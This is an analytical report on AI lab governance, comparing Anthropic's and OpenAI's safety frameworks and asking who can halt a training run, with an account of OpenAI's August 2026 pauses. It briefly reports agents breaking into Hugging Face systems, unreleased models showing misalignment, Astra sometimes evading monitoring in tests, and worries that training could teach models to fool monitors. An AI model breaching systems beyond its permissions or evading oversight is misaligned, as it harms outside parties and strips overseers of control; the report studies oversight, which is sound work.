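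Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. The 30-day gap is the longest the policy allows. Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release. This is probably one of the two main models in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where it is listed only as "Model 2". The report also has a section on a review before internal deployment. Version 3.4 does not require such a review, so Anthropic seems to have a check on internal use that it has not written into the policy.

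Constantin also reports that the filters meant to catch bioweapons-related requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic therefore downgraded one of its February verdicts. The policy had made the chief executive and the RSO responsible for judging whether the February assessment was adequate. The episode supports regular reporting, since the company corrected itself in public, but the correction took about six months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, provided it was not leaving out the worst.

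METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises no complaints about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommends better staff surveys on the internal use of models, with larger samples and more precise answer options. A separate version of the review covers the report as it stood on 27 April, while the updated one takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Outside reviewers can evidently influence a report's contents even after the executives have approved it.

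It is unclear whether the board and the LTBT have ever had to approve a report under the marginal-risk exception. If Anthropic had relied on marginal risk in the February report, it would have had to include a comparison with its competitors. The report's closing chapter has a long section on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier, but no section making that comparison. This suggests that the exception did not apply in February, though the evidence is weak because the comparison could be elsewhere in the report. It also doesn't show whether the exception applied in August.

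### Stopping a run without a pause procedure

Section 4 of version 3.4, on governance, contains no procedure for pausing a training run. Its eight items deal with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, access to reports, complaints, employee agreements, internal and external compliance reviews, and changes to the policy. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to develop a pause procedure and run exercises for it, but version 3.4 no longer includes that promise.

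The policy now mostly expresses a willingness to pause. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where no commitment requires it. It sets no trigger for such a pause and doesn't name anyone to decide on one. It firmly commits to delaying development only in scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing.

The RSO may still be able to stop a run by refusing to approve it, but this power is much stronger before training starts. Once the run is under way, the RSO would have to argue that continuing it is a new "relevant" decision, and training would go on in the meantime. The chief executive can presumably order a halt under his ordinary authority, but the run continues unless he or the RSO acts.

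On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Neither journalist identifies who made the decision or links it to a clause in the policy. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost for safety, but it came before pretraining began, so nobody had to stop a run in progress.

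Amodei called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. As chief executive, he would be one of the two people making the final determination on a Risk Report that raised the question.

Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to Nolan. Unlike the rest of Anthropic's arrangements for internal use, the 14-day rule keeps a new model out of capabilities research for a fixed time even if nobody objects. It takes effect only after training has finished, and version 3.4 does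 not include it.

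## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the final decision on a launch. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the board of directors may reverse the decision. OpenAI also has a written rule that development must halt once a model becomes dangerous enough, but does not name anyone to apply it.

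The current text is version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August 2026, promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post about a forthcoming model, still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer one by early December.

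Version 2 covers three dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

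A model that reaches the High capability threshold needs strong security during development and further safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards against the risk during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, already had an advisory group, a chief executive who made the final decision and a board that could overrule it. Version 2 mainly changed what information the board receives without asking.

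| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who prepares the evidence | The Preparedness team | OpenAI names no team |
| Who advises | The SAG | The SAG |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee |
| What the board receives | Monthly reports and a copy of each case the SAG sends to leadership | "Visibility into processes" for a board committee, which can require reports |
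| What the board may do | Reverse a decision or mandate another course | Reverse a decision or mandate another course |
| When OpenAI tests a model | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it |

Under the beta, the SAG's chair sent each case to leadership and shared it with the board, so the directors could have read it before anyone made a decision. They were to receive documents "without needing to proactively ask". In version 2, OpenAI removed that phrase, the monthly report and the rule about sharing cases. It no longer promises to send the directors everything it used to, though it may still do so. OpenAI lists twelve changes in the version 2 change log and describes the one on governance only as a clarification of the process.

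The test for a launch also changed. In 2023, OpenAI planned to score each model's risk twice, with and without its safeguards. It could launch a model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. By 2025 OpenAI considered it a mistake to rerun the same capability tests on a model with safeguards. Under version 2, it assesses each safeguard separately and then judges whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

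That approach makes more technical sense, since a model can keep a dangerous ability even if its safeguards make the ability very hard to use. But it leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides what is sufficient. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. It concluded that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment.

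### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies. It covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as AI agents that only staff use if they substantially advance the capability frontier. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has the final say in ambiguous cases, one of the few decisions OpenAI leaves to the group.

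Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside experts or laboratory studies. The SAG also considers how reliable the tests were and any other evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision.

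If a model crosses a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work and the residual risk. The report should mention any notable limitations of that information. OpenAI does not specify who writes either report.

The SAG then has three options:

1. It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment.
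2. It can request more evidence about how well the safeguards work.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for deployment.

The list does not include an outright recommendation against launching. If the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, its task is to suggest what would make the launch acceptable, such as restricting access to trusted customers. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The beta contained nearly the same instruction, but it also said that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort, a statement OpenAI left out of version 2.

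All three options concern a proposed deployment, and the SAG has no equivalent list for a training run. It can make "other recommendations" to leadership about longer-term changes or investments needed for future models, but that seems a poor fit for recommending an immediate halt to a run.

### One person decides

The decision-making rules are in Appendix B, which is one page long. "OpenAI Leadership" there means one person, "the CEO or a person designated by them". This person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to launch.

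At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the corresponding decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's chief executive does not need anyone else's agreement and can choose anyone as a designee, including the head of safety or an executive whose job is to sell the model. OpenAI does not promise to tell the board or the public who the designee is. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first release of a model at the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the tests and safeguards but did not name whoever approved the launch.

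The SAG depends heavily on OpenAI's leadership, which it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them and chooses the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG", so a majority of members apparently cannot overrule the chair. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who had opposed several launches. OpenAI doesn't say whether leadership can remove a member during a term.

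Leadership doesn't have to wait for the SAG either. OpenAI states that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", and that the group therefore cannot "filibuster", meaning that it cannot delay a launch by withholding its recommendation or asking for more study. The SAG is still supposed to review every deployment that the framework covers, but the chief executive can decide before it finishes.

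There is a reasonable case for this clause, because the chief executive should not have to wait for an advisory group to meet before stopping a model that is behaving dangerously. However, the clause applies equally to decisions that increase risk. OpenAI could have let leadership halt work without the SAG while requiring a finding from the group before a launch.

Some staff might notice if the chief executive overrode the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the SAG and the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation or to record the reasons for any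 decision by leadership to reject it.

### What the board would need to know

OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" where necessary. On paper, this is a broader power than that of Anthropic's board, which votes on a risk decision only under the marginal-risk exception. OpenAI does not limit reversals to one direction, so its directors could block a launch that the chief executive had approved or order one that the chief executive had refused.

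The power to require another course of action seems broad enough to include stopping a training run, although OpenAI doesn't mention training in that passage.

Version 2 divides oversight between the board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but only the board has the stated power to reverse a decision. If the committee objected to a decision, it would have to persuade the full board to reverse it, and OpenAI sets no deadline for the board to act.

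To stop a launch in time, the directors would need to know when it was planned and, most importantly, whether the chief executive intended to depart from the SAG's recommendation. They would also need to see that recommendation and the two reports, and have enough time to question the staff and vote. Version 2 guarantees none of this. "Visibility into processes" could mean a copy of every recommendation or an occasional presentation on how the SAG works. The committee can demand any report it wants, but it must first know that there is something to ask about.

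If the SAG finds that a model's safeguards are too weak, the chief executive can disagree, accept the residual risk and release the model. Appendix B does not require anyone to tell the committee before the release. Under the beta version of the framework, the board would have received the SAG's case at the same time as the chief executive.

Reversing a launch can still help if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, because OpenAI can withdraw it, although attackers may already have used it. OpenAI cannot recall a model once it has released the weights for anyone to download.

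During training, the committee may have no decision to review or reverse, because the chief executive can let a run continue without making one.

### The rule on halting development

OpenAI's halt rule appears in a table that pairs each capability threshold with "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". In all three capability areas, the guideline for a Critical model is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not contain such a standard, and its example safeguards and required security practices are for High models.

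For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, with software tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological threat by itself.

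The self-improvement threshold has an early and a late indicator. The early one is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The late one is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, with each new generation of models taking about four weeks instead of about twenty. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have developed about three generations before the late indicator required a halt. An earlier halt would therefore depend on someone recognising the early indicator.

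#### When the halt ends

Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, even if it has not put them in place. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI requires Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The fairest reading of the two passages together is that OpenAI must specify adequate safeguards and then put them in place before work continues.

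OpenAI does not name anyone to write or approve the Critical standard. If it added the standard to the framework, the SAG would review the change and leadership would decide, as with any other recommendation. The chief executive therefore probably has the authority to approve a restart, though the board could reverse that decision.

It is also unclear whether "further development" means only more training of the model that crossed the threshold or also includes work on its successors. In the beta, OpenAI defined development as the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology, and it exempted work that made a model safer. Version 2 contains neither the definition nor the exemption. Exempting safety work would be sensible, since OpenAI might need to train a dangerous model further to make it less dangerous, but a company could also describe a lot of ordinary training as safety work.

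#### Who would declare a halt

The SAG can determine that a model is Critical when it reviews the Capabilities Report. The report is due before deployment, so it may come after training has finished. OpenAI will test a checkpoint earlier if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development, but does not specify who makes that judgment or how often to test. The SAG can request a deep dive if automated tests indicate that a model may be approaching the Critical threshold.

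Even a finding by the SAG might not stop the run, because the rule does not identify who must halt the work. The SAG oversees the framework, reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership makes all final decisions, so the chief executive or the designee would probably give the order.

If a halt needs an order from the chief executive, the rule is considerably weaker, because the halt is mandatory only once the chief executive agrees that the model is Critical. Version 2 does not explain what happens to the run if the SAG thinks a model has crossed the threshold and the chief executive disagrees. Training would presumably continue while they argued, and no researcher or security officer has written authority to stop it.

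An example in the beta supports this reading. In it, staff discover a much better way of prompting models and forecast that the cyber risk will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The SAG accepts the forecast "and the CEO agrees", which triggers the rule against training the model further without enough safeguards. The board then chooses not to overrule the plan. OpenAI evidently saw the chief executive's agreement as part of the process but did not describe what would happen without it.

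In the scenario, a forecast is enough to stop training, which is a strength that version 2 lacks. Under version 2, models that OpenAI expects to become Critical need "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development, but the instruction to halt appears only beside the Critical threshold.

OpenAI seems to have regarded these rules as unfinished. It wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026 it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, apparently without having published an update. When it announced its planned revisions in August, OpenAI said that its safety, security and research teams are "expected to pause" activity after certain serious alerts from its monitoring system. Version 2 does not include this duty.

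### Urgent cases

Appendix B has a fast-track clause for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety has changed. Under it, "we" can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, whereas the beta version gave that right to the Preparedness team. The new wording might let more people make the request, or it might leave everyone expecting someone else to make it.

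Under the clause, the SAG's chair "should" also coordinate with leadership for an immediate reaction as needed. This is useful because the chair can go to the chief executive before the group has finished its work. But the clause sets no deadline for the review and does not pause the activity during it. The chief executive or the designee still decides. The process also depends on having a report to review, and the first sign of trouble during training may instead be an unusual log entry in the middle of the night.

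In 2023, OpenAI planned for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practise their default responses to emergencies and see how these held up under commercial pressure. Version 2 "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continuously attacking and assessing the company's safeguards. That work can test whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, but not whether the person on duty knows whom to call or is allowed to stop a run.

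### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document does not replace version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and it cites Appendix B of that version for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

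The new document sets a lower threshold for harm than Version 2, which deals with harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document covers models that could materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. The document applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models in internal use, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

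One sentence bears directly on halt authority. A model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the residual risk is acceptable. This implies that continued development needs approval, which version 2 never clearly states. But OpenAI doesn't identify who gives that approval or when a training run would need it.

If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk, but the document does not require development to stop. It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. The top tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in version 2, but has no halt rule attached. A regulator who read only this document would not learn that OpenAI had a halt rule. The fuller text that goes to the EU's AI Office may be more explicit.

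OpenAI also says it has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff use the plan to judge an incident's severity and notify the right teams, and response teams then act to contain it if necessary. Containment could well include stopping a training run. If it does, the most practical rule about who can stop a run is in this internal plan, which the public document only outlines.

### Which board can reverse a decision?

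Version 2 refers to the "OpenAI Board of Directors". OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company that has its own board. OpenAI has not updated Appendix B to reflect the new structure.

The best evidence is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation's board. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework defines the committee as part of the board that can reverse decisions. Together, these descriptions suggest that the power to reverse decisions most likely belongs to the Foundation's directors, but OpenAI could argue that "the Board" now means the directors of the company that trains and sells the models. Its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the reorganisation, may settle the point or give the committee powers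 that the framework does not mention.

In a dispute, the directors of a nonprofit may be more willing to delay a profitable launch than those of a company with investors. They may also be further from daily operations and depend more on what the company's executives choose to tell them, which would make the loss of the automatic reports in 2025 more serious.

A third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, has a smaller role. The company is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its directors oversee the models' risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI does not say that these directors can reverse a decision. They might be able to refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they probably could not stop a training run in the United States.

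### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper found that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. CTech reported that OpenAI presented the change as a way to integrate safety more closely with development.

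OpenAI disputes the report. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, and the disagreement is mainly over whether they still count as a team.

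If OpenAI had closed the Preparedness team in 2024, it would have left a large gap in the written process. Under the beta framework, the team ran the tests, kept the risk scores up to date, forecast new dangers, wrote the monthly report to the board and could ask for a fast-track review. Version 2 does not mention the team, so OpenAI could close it without breaching the framework. This is partly because version 2 says so little about who produces the evidence.

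The Head of Preparedness, one of several officials who can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the written role most directly in doubt. In the statement, the spokesperson did not say whether anyone still holds that post.

An earlier reorganisation may have mattered more for version 2, in which the SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. It is unclear whether the SAG's partner is now that executive or Jain. If it is the executive, the person who runs research would also be helping to oversee limits on their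 own department's models.

The three research leaders cover the same three areas as version 2 of the framework, so splitting the work by subject fits it in that respect. But some dangers span more than one area. OpenAI warns in version 2 that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the company's monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Without a separate Preparedness team, the SAG is the only staff group that version 2 clearly makes responsible for looking at all the risks together, and the chief executive can decide without it.

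## OpenAI's training pauses of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused or delayed several kinds of work on its most capable models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI acted because it discovered in July that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, and found in August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Only the Astra finding falls under the halt rule in the company's Preparedness Framework.

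### From the July breach to the August posts

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for models in training and later restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

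In the same post, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on "our latest models intended for deployment". It gave no dates, but the pause began in July. By 30 July, chief executive Sam Altman had said the breach forced the company to pause training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. If the pause began when the code service went down, it ended in early August, before OpenAI reached any conclusion about Astra.

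That conclusion came on the night of 6 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, said that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights.

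On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It was running smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. OpenAI said a "significant number" of other workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems.

### What stopped and what continued

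| What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet-capable tools | From the discovery of the breach until OpenAI cleared each workload | Cleared workloads, under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | Two weeks, starting in July | Smaller-scale work after the pause, under stricter controls |
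| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August until each workload complied | Astra training and tests that already complied |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | The large run, which had restarted |

From 7 August, work on Astra could continue only in environments that met the security requirements. This rule applied regardless of the work's own risk, so training that would make Astra better at hacking could proceed in an approved environment, and even harmless experiments had to wait if they were in an older one. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first to minimize delays to it.

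The restrictions slowed work on Astra much more than OpenAI's work overall. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power measured, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

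In a commentary on the announcement, Mowshowitz counted three pauses after the initial shutdown and judged that those still in effect were less than a full stop but more than empty talk. He quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown "impacts further-out releases".

It is unclear whether OpenAI interrupted its largest run or only postponed it. The company called the run "planned" in August, but wrote in a 1 September post that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, an interview by the journalist Alex Heath in Sources, describes the run as delayed. The two-week pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can stop training already under way.

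### Did the framework require a full halt?

OpenAI's halt rule requires the company to stop further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had published no such standard by 7 August, so on a strict reading, all further development of Astra should have stopped that day, including work that met the new security requirements.

Forlini came closest to the strict reading when she wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached the threshold. She did not accuse the company of breaking that commitment, and no prominent critic seems to have argued for the full strict reading.

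OpenAI described its duty more loosely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), based on the company's statement, reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by" the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also refers to a requirement for safeguards "even for internal deployment". Both passages describe a duty to add safeguards, which OpenAI could meet while continuing some of the work. Goryachev (2026), writing on his own website, also treated the partial pause as OpenAI acting under its framework.

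There are two ways to defend this looser reading. The first is that the halt rule applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and "cannot rule out" is not a finding that Astra had reached it. On 7 August, OpenAI had only failed to show that Astra was below the threshold.

This defence is weak because OpenAI doesn't usually wait for certainty. In the system card, it treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, though it acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. If it had treated Astra as Critical on the same basis, the halt rule would have applied on 7 August. The defence also no longer applied from 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. The large run for future versions of Astra had restarted four days earlier, and OpenAI announced no new halt.

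The better defence is that the new security requirements were the missing standard. Under the halt rule, OpenAI must specify adequate safeguards, but the rule does not require it to publish them in the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. In its 1 September post, it included a section on the safeguards a model like Astra needs, which must cover both misuse by attackers and harmful actions the model takes on its own.

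Outsiders cannot tell whether this standard was complete when OpenAI first relied on it. On 7 August, OpenAI was already judging Astra workloads against the new requirements while still putting them in place. If it had fully specified the requirements by then, it could let compliant work continue without breaking the rule. But if it settled important parts later, some development went ahead before OpenAI had met the condition for ending a halt.

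The second defence is plausible, but it leaves the halt rule with little force, because OpenAI could avoid a full halt by writing the standard when it was needed and deciding for itself that the standard was good enough.

In another respect, OpenAI did more than the rule required, because the two-week pause responded to a breach that did not involve Astra and covered models that OpenAI had not found to be Critical. Altman told Heath that the company was also slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Misalignment is not one of the framework's three capability areas, so a model could misbehave badly in training without triggering the halt rule. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

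### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI did not identify who ordered the pauses in its posts of 7 and 18 August. It wrote "we" throughout and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the chief executive or the board. Its executives did not identify who ordered them in later statements either. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the pauses to reporters on 18 August. Either man could presumably have ordered them.

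The most detailed account comes from *Wired*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. *Wired* reported that the main person handling the response to the breach was Amelia Glaese, the vice president who took over safety from Johannes Heidecke. She worked closely with Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder. The account doesn't show whose approval they needed to stop a training run, and it concerns the July breach rather than the decision about Astra.

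According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), Glaese said that "we have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development", which vary with the level of risk. *Wired* reported that Dylan Scandinaro no longer served as head of preparedness, the senior post for catastrophic risks. It is unclear whether anyone held that title when OpenAI assessed Astra.

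OpenAI may have followed the framework's procedure on the night of 6 August. It may also have relied on the ordinary authority of its executives, particularly in July, when the framework's thresholds were not at issue and staff needed to contain a breach quickly. The public record does not settle this, so although it is good evidence that OpenAI can pause training, it does little to establish who there has the authority to halt it.

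### The 30-minute stop rule

The clearest written authority to halt activity at OpenAI belongs to staff, under a rule the company published on 18 August. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends its highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, they "are expected to pause the activity".

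Unresolved doubt is therefore enough to stop an activity, and the rule does not require staff to get an executive's approval first. OpenAI says in the system card that the alerts go to people "who can stop workloads as appropriate".

The rule applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The published rule does not mention pretraining.

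Some press reports made the rule sound stricter than it is. eWeek reported that a flagged process "is immediately halted" if staff cannot clear the alert in time, which suggests an automatic shutdown. OpenAI's wording leaves the halt to people and uses "expected", which is weaker than "must". OpenAI also calls the arrangement its "current implementation", so it could presumably change the rule without amending the framework.

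It is also unclear how much has to stop. In reinforcement learning, "the activity" could mean one suspicious attempt at a task or the whole run. Forlini took it to mean the training run or evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether the company would just discard the bad attempt and continue training, which he worried could teach models to fool the monitors. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, replied that many details still "need ironing out". Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

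OpenAI does not say whether one objection is enough to stop a run if the three teams disagree. If a security engineer wanted to stop a run that a researcher thought was safe, a strict reading of the rule would favour the engineer, because the teams would not have conclusively cleared the alert. The rule lets staff halt an activity, but OpenAI does not say who can let it resume.

A dangerous activity could continue for an hour after OpenAI's monitoring detects a problem, even if everyone meets the deadlines. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detection, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond.

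The rule only works if there is an alert. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model sometimes succeeded, although the company found it less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. Because only a suspected security violation triggers the rule, a model could also reach a Critical capability during training without triggering it. The decision would then return to the SAG and the chief executive.

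### The restart and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. It wrote that the new safety and security requirements were now in place, but again used "we" and did not name who had approved the restart. Earlier in August, it had also wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. In a post on 1 September, it gave results from alignment tests on Astra but did not explain which evidence justified the restart.

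In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The restart was consistent with this view, since OpenAI had added safeguards and was still holding back some smaller runs. But the company resumed its largest run while its chief scientist thought alignment and monitoring were still unsolved.

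By 1 September, OpenAI had gone from saying it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity to finding that it did. Some of the best evidence came from tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken through the protections of a widely used browser and could run its own code on the computer. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took less than 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw that let an ordinary user gain much greater control of a hardened operating system.

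Results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One route to the Critical threshold requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened systems, which leaves room for judgment. OpenAI appears to have chosen the more cautious classification. The system card also lists Astra as High for biological and chemical risks and below High for AI self-improvement.

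OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but initially limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to the system card, the best public account of the approval, OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. In the framework's terms, this means that Altman or someone he had designated approved the release. OpenAI did not publish the recommendation, but the wording suggests that the SAG and the decision-maker agreed.

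The company therefore documented the decision to launch Astra more fully than the decisions to pause it. It identified who advised on the launch, what evidence they had, and, at least by role, who made the decision. The public record contains no comparable account of the pauses or the restart.

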